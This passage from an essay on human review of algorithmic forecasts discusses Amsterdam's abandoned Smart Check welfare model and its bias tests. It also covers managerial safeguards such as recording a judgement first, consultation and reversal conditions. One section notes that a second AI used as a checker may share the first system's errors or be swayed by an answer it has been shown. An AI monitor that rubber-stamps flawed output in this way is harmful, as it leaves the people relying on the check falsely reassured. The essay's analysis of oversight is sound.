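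A reviewer can't be a safeguard without authority to reject the forecast, but authority isn't enough. The judges in Green's examples had plenty of it. Using authority can also require an extra step. In Allegheny, staff needed a supervisor's approval to ignore a "mandatory" label, and they still left 34% of the families with that label uninvestigated. The extra step evidently didn't stop them from disagreeing, though it may have prevented some correct overrides.

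The most direct experimental evidence is about penalties. In the laboratory study of bonuses, they led people to follow an AI against their own better judgement. In Colorado, staff faced no professional consequences for ignoring the score, yet they recorded looking at it in at least 73% of cases. An organisation therefore doesn't have to punish disagreement to get people to consult a forecast. Nobody has run a field trial comparing reviewers who face a penalty with reviewers who don't.

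Feedback should help reviewers learn which of their overrides were right, but neither child-protection study tested whether it does. When staff decide not to investigate, the family often never learns about the report, and staff may hear nothing more unless someone reports the child again. An employer also learns little about the applicants it rejects, but it could interview a few of them, chosen at random, to check its decisions.

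Counting overrides is a poor way to find out whether review is working. If a manager agrees with 98% of recommendations, the software may be excellent or she may not be reading them. Green reports that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the decisions are really automated. If a firm took this too literally, its managers could start overriding good recommendations to prove that they are paying attention. The fault in Allegheny suggests a better test, in which a firm gives reviewers a set of old cases, puts wrong forecasts on some of them, and records how many wrong and how many right forecasts the reviewers reject.

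## Organisational safeguards and Amsterdam's abandoned welfare model

Someone who reviews individual cases can reject a bad forecast, but usually can't decide whether the organisation should use the forecasts. Amsterdam faced that decision with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city began work on it in 2019, tested it on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it. The case is unusually well documented because the city opened its files to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that officials also ran the reporters' tests on confidential data and sent back the totals.

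### What Smart Check predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and passes anything suspicious to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home unannounced, and the payments may arrive late. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an MIT Technology Review article. The city wanted a model to take over the caseworker's first screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find a real problem more often. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from having to repay debts.

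Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They also chose a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the score.

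The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which is not the same as fraudulent. It learned this from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that staff had labelled these partly by subjective judgement. If caseworkers had been unfairly suspicious of one group, the model could learn the same bias. The past cases were also unusual. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that more than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

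### Choosing a measure of fairness

A model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. These are Lighthouse's figures for the first version of Smart Check:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
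| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the others were labelled as needing investigation. When groups differ in this way, making a model fairer by one measure generally makes it less fair by another.

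The city chose the second row because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and officials wanted to spread that burden evenly. This was a moral choice that they could not have settled with data.

Amsterdam first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often.

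To correct the model, the developers gave more weight in training to past cases of non-Western applicants who had not needed investigation and Western applicants who had, and less weight to the others. This weakened the link in the data between a foreign nationality and a problem application. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged the two groups about equally often. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and the model became less fair to parents, whom it had already treated worse than other people. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

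### Objections from welfare recipients

In late 2021 the city presented the project to its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, after further meetings, the council advised the city to stop. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the members thought it was discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of risk. They also objected to the lack of democratic control, and thought that processing everyone's personal data was out of proportion to the small number of irregularities (about 3% of applications were fraudulent).

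The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have approved of the project because its members were too afraid of another scandal. A few years earlier, the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that correcting the model for nationality did not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, for example, and that correcting it for migrant women would not do the same for those in particular postcodes. He also doubted that the city should use past records to judge what people would do next.

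### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through Smart Check. Lighthouse found that investigations mostly increased and were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. The bias had also changed direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. The caseworkers had been biased against the same groups.

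Lighthouse thinks the score needed to trigger an investigation was too low, which is unsurprising for a model trained on data with so many problem cases. The city could easily have raised that threshold. The change in the bias is harder to explain.

The city was more favourable in its evaluation, concluding that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but that the test for bias was inconclusive. MIT Technology Review reports that caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot, while Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced their screening. If Lighthouse is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

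A pilot of this size can easily leave doubt about bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 110 women and 90 men, a gap of 22%. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to improve the model and find out whether it was biased.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council supported his decision the following April. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

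### Was it worth trying?

For that money, Amsterdam learned that the model was not clearly better than its staff, and learned this before the model had screened many thousands of people. It also found that its caseworkers were biased, which might have gone unmeasured without Smart Check.

The pilot exposed real applicants to needless investigations, and the Participation Council had warned of discrimination about a year before the pilot began. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, asked whether the money would have been better spent on staff to meet people in person.

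The city then went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had just measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept because many objections to the model also applied to the caseworkers. By mid-2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process. Stopping was reasonable because the pilot had shown no clear benefit to weigh against the risk of discrimination, but it did not address the caseworkers' bias.

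Several things made it easier for Amsterdam to abandon the model. The pilot lasted a few months, so the caseworkers were still there to take over. The city had decided in advance that it wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias, so its staff could recognise a poor result. Outside critics had put their objections in writing, and councillors could ask about them. The decision also belonged to an elected official rather than the team that had spent years building the model.

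A company can arrange most of this itself. The safeguards below are listed in the order they apply during a decision. They use the earlier example of a manager who is considering cutting her customer support team from nine people to six. Each of the nine now answers 40 calls a day, for a total of 360. Suppose her AI system forecasts that a new chatbot will reduce this to 240 calls a day, which six people could answer at the same rate.

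### Writing down the question

Before looking at any forecast, the manager writes down the decision, her options and whom each option would affect. She might later use the forecast to judge whether six people can handle the calls, but her decision is how to run customer support next year. She could also keep nine people and answer faster, or wait until someone leaves. The people affected include the three who would lose their jobs, the six who would stay, and customers who can't manage with a chatbot.

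This step is meant to prevent errors of relevance, in which a manager uses a good forecast to settle a question it doesn't cover. It takes perhaps half an hour. Most of the evidence for it is indirect, such as the experiment in which one added sentence made chat assistants much more careful about cause and effect. Nobody seems to have tested whether managers who write down the question make better decisions.

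### Recording a judgement before seeing the forecast

Next, the manager writes down her own estimate and her reasons, because even experts find it hard to judge independently once they have seen a machine's answer. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

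Asking for a judgement first is one kind of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they can accept AI advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three kinds. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in each. A simulated AI suggested what to replace, but picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The analysis covered 199 people, and the three forcing steps worked about equally well.

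| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right one when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Made the same wrong choice as the AI | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to copy the AI's mistakes, but they still did much worse on meals the AI got wrong than people with no AI. Forcing also didn't improve overall results. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with a forcing step were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. If that small loss is real, forcing would be worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five.

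Two later trials fit this pattern. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested trainee teachers in China on 12 classroom problems with AI advice, half of it misleading. When the advice was misleading, people who had recorded their own judgement before seeing it had 1.9 times the odds of reaching the experts' answer. When the advice was good, they did slightly worse, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

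*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 70 American doctors who worked on difficult diagnoses with an AI that scored nearly 90% by itself. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, not a significant difference. But the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's treatment. Because the AI's advice was so good, doctors could prevent few errors by forming their own judgement first.

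Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. The steps were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy hard thinking. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and others got no extra questions. The assumptions group accepted faulty drafts less often than the group that considered changes, but not significantly less often than the group with no extra questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less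 accurate than the group with no extra questions.

Users don't much like forcing steps. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated systems with these steps 2.95 out of 5 for complexity, compared with 2.64 for the simpler designs. They were also slightly less keen to use them often, though that difference was not significant. A firm shouldn't choose a design by asking which one staff prefer, because the people who most liked and trusted the AI tended to do worst when it was wrong. Similarly, Ghosh and colleagues' participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, but the people who answered them accepted the largest number of faulty drafts.

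The manager should therefore record her judgement when she has reason to doubt the forecast, or when the decision involves more than prediction. Recording theirs took the doctors about a minute longer per case, which is trivial for a decision about three jobs but adds up over 200 orders of bread. She might do better to skip this step for routine predictions by a system with an excellent record.

### Asking for a range and for what is missing

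A single forecast of 240 calls doesn't show how wrong it could be. If the manager asks for a range and gets 210 to 330, she can see that six people might have to answer between 35 and 55 calls each. She may decide that 55 is too many, even though 40, based on the single forecast, looked fine.

Showing managers the uncertainty may not change what they do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on reliance, lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects and showing the AI's uncertainty among those with none. So managers should have to use the range, for example by planning for each end of it. This takes longer, and the range may be too narrow, as with the chat assistants discussed earlier.

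She also needs to ask what the target variable leaves out. The system predicts the number of calls, not their length. A chatbot will probably handle the easy ones, so the calls that remain may be harder. If the average call lengthens from 6 to 9 minutes, 40 calls would take six hours instead of four, and the staff would have a much more tiring day even if the forecast was exactly right.

### Consulting the people affected

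The support team could have told her about the length of calls. People affected by a decision often know things that aren't in the data, and they may object to things a model's designers never saw as a problem. In Amsterdam, the developers dropped age from the model on the Participation Council's advice.

Managers can badly misjudge what other people want. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK about using AI that would decide benefit claims faster than human staff but wrongly reject more people. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than non-recipients to accept the AI. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when paid for accurate guesses. Telling people that they could appeal to a human changed their opinions little.

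This is good evidence for consulting people, though it doesn't show that doing so leads to better decisions. Consultation takes time, and people who might lose their jobs have a reason to exaggerate the difficulties. Those consulted may also reject the whole idea. Amsterdam accepted the council's advice about variables but not its advice to stop, and the council then withdrew from the project. Before consulting people, an organisation should decide which parts of the plan are still open and tell them, including whether the plan could be dropped.

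### A named person who answers for the decision

When a decision goes badly, the manager can blame the forecast, the analysts can blame the data, and the supplier can say its software only gave advice. Naming one person in advance as responsible for the decision makes it harder to shift blame this way. This requires almost no resources, but the person needs the authority to say no and protection from becoming the scapegoat for a system someone else chose.

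Making one person answerable for using a forecast can also make that person too cautious. Groot Wassink told the city council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm proved heavily biased, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. He faced much less criticism for the caseworkers' bias, which was older and had no clear starting date. A company can reduce this problem by also holding that person answerable for the results of not using the forecast.

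Having to explain a decision may make managers question AI advice, but this idea was proposed without being tested on managers, and people who answer to a boss who likes the AI may simply follow its advice. Amsterdam is one case in which a named person did stop a project.

### Conditions for reversal

People who have spent a year on a project are reluctant to call it a failure, and they can usually find some figure that has improved, so it helps to agree beforehand on what would make them stop. Before cutting any jobs, the manager could move three people to other work for three months and promise to bring them back if callers wait more than five minutes on average over any two weeks, or if two of the remaining six resign. If each of the three earns £2,500 a month, the trial would delay savings of up to £22,500, less the value of their other work. If she dismissed them immediately and the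 forecast was wrong, she would have to recruit and train replacements.

The conditions must be ones a good system could meet. Amsterdam required that its model cause no unwanted discrimination, which the city couldn't confirm with certainty. No test on 1,600 people could have confirmed it, and the caseworkers would have failed the same requirement. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts explains that preventing discrimination completely is almost impossible, partly because people can establish it only after it has happened. A more useful rule might have set the largest acceptable gap between groups, applied the same limit to caseworkers, and specified how many cases were needed to measure the gap.

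Even a sensible condition will sometimes stop a good project because of bad luck. For example, a flu outbreak could lengthen the waiting times for two weeks. The manager can allow for this with a short extension, provided she decides its length at the start. No trials have compared organisations that set such conditions with organisations that don't.

### Reviewing outcomes and overrides

After some months, the firm should compare three records: the manager's first estimate, the forecast and her final figure. Researchers use the same three to measure reliance, for example in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). A common measure of how much weight someone gave the advice is

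weight = (final figure − first estimate) ÷ (forecast − first estimate).

If a manager first expects 300 calls, sees a forecast of 240 and settles on 270, the weight she gives the forecast is (270 − 300) ÷ (240 − 300), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the forecast, and 1 means she adopted it. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, averaged 0.51, and they relied more on the AI when they were short of time.

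Whether a weight of 0.5 is right depends on past accuracy. She should move further towards the forecasts if they have been consistently closer to the truth than her first estimates, and less if her estimates have been closer. Nobody can calculate the weight unless she records her judgement first, which is another reason to do so. These figures measure only prediction, so for overrides based on values, such as keeping nine people because 55 calls a day is too many, the reviewer has to read the reasons and ask whether they still seem good.

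The review should also include outcomes that the forecast didn't cover, such as resignations, sick leave and complaints. The firm may not collect the data the review needs, and a manager who makes only two such decisions a year will take a long time to learn how accurate she is. Firms can learn faster by planting errors among real recommendations, as in the tests of reviewers described earlier. *The extended hollowed mind* suggests also recording how long people spend checking and how good their evidence is, but this is still only a proposal.

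### Jasanoff's four questions

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, wrote in 2003 that governments had developed elaborate methods of prediction, which tended to hide what the governments did not know. She proposed adding "technologies of humility", methods for thinking about the limits of prediction. They cover framing (what is the purpose?), vulnerability (who will be hurt?), distribution (who benefits?) and learning (how can we know?). These questions make a good short review of social and cultural effects, because most such effects have no place in a forecast of sales or costs. The table applies them to Smart Check and to the invented case of the supermarket chain that owns a town's only shop.

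| Question | Smart Check | The town's only shop |
|---|---|---|
| Framing: what is the problem? | Is it that some people claim too much, or that others never claim what they are entitled to? | Is it one shop's losses, or how the town will get food and where people will meet? |
| Vulnerability: who could be hurt, and why them? | Applicants with no savings, for whom a late payment means missed rent | People without cars, and those who speak the minority language mainly in the shop |
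| Distribution: who gains and who pays? | The city saves money, while innocent applicants go through investigations | The chain saves £600,000, while residents pay for travel and lose a meeting place |
| Learning: how would we find out, and who decides what it means? | Recheck some applications that the model passed, and ask applicants about the investigations | Follow loneliness and language use in towns where shops have closed, with residents' help |

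De Zwart asked why the city built Smart Check instead of an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The same data might have served either purpose. Testing the model for accuracy or bias would not have led anyone to this alternative.

Jasanoff holds that vulnerability depends on people's histories and social ties as well as on the categories in official statistics. A review that lists "older residents" may miss the widower who talks to nobody else that day. Cultural effects are most likely to come up in such a review, provided the firm asks people who know the town.

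Learning is hard because people can draw different lessons from the same events. De Koning thought the Smart Check team needed more time, de Zwart thought the idea was wrong from the start, and Berkers thought the city had avoided dealing with its own caseworkers. If a firm lets only the project team write the final report, it will probably get a conclusion like de Koning's.

Managers still have to decide how to weigh the answers, and two people could fill in the table identically but disagree about closing the shop. No experiment has shown that the questions improve decisions. But they take little effort to use, and a blank box in the table is easy to notice.

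### One AI checking another, and rewards for agreement

Having a second AI check the first can look reassuring but protect very little. Suppose 10 of every 100 forecasts are badly wrong. A checker that makes independent mistakes and catches 80% of the bad forecasts would miss two. But a checker that learned from similar data and relies on the same sales records might share most of the first system's mistakes. If it caught only 20%, eight bad forecasts would get through, all marked as checked.

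An AI told to work independently may still be influenced by an answer it has been shown. Everett and colleagues instructed theirs to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but saw signs in the transcripts that the answer had influenced it. The same may happen to a second AI that is given the first one's forecast, so it should at least start without that forecast, and preferably with different data.

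A second AI is probably more useful for narrow checks, such as finding arithmetic mistakes, mixed-up dates or missing weeks of data. It could also list groups the plan doesn't mention. But it can't consent on their behalf, and someone still has to answer for the decision.

Rewarding staff for agreeing with the model is worse than having no safeguard, because it gives them a reason to follow advice they think is wrong, as it did in the experiment on bonuses and at naviHealth. It also means that a high rate of agreement no longer shows that managers find the forecasts convincing. Paying them for overrides would create the same problems in reverse. A firm that wants to reward something could reward well-explained decisions, whether they follow the forecast or override it, although someone would have to spend time reading the explanations.

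### When procedures become paperwork

Amsterdam did most of what guides to responsible AI recommend. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of data protection, human rights and other effects of AI. One employee would check a flagged application, a second would investigate it and a third would make the final decision. Staff would get training and written instructions to prevent automation bias. De Zwart acknowledged all this but thought the city had used every available safeguard and still gone ahead with a bad idea. IJmker worried that so many protocols had hidden the political questions, such as whether the city should be profiling people at all.

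Documentation can also become outdated. The register entry describes Smart Check as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer to almost all groups. Those claims date from before the pilot, but they were still in the entry when the city last changed it, in September 2025. The entry does mark the model as out of use.

Procedures are more likely to become a formality when they apply to every decision. If a shop had to consult residents and name a responsible director before each bread order, staff would soon be giving the same answers on the form every day, and they would be used to ignoring it by the time an important decision came up. It would be better to keep the full procedure for decisions that are hard to reverse or could seriously hurt someone. For bread orders, an occasional check of the leftovers and empty shelves is enough.

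A firm can also check which answer to each question on its form would change the decision. If the manager would cut the support team whatever the staff told her, meeting them is only for show, and it may do harm by persuading the board that somebody has dealt with the staff's concerns. She should either agree on an answer that would make her reconsider, such as calls taking 50% longer, or leave that part of the form blank and explain why.
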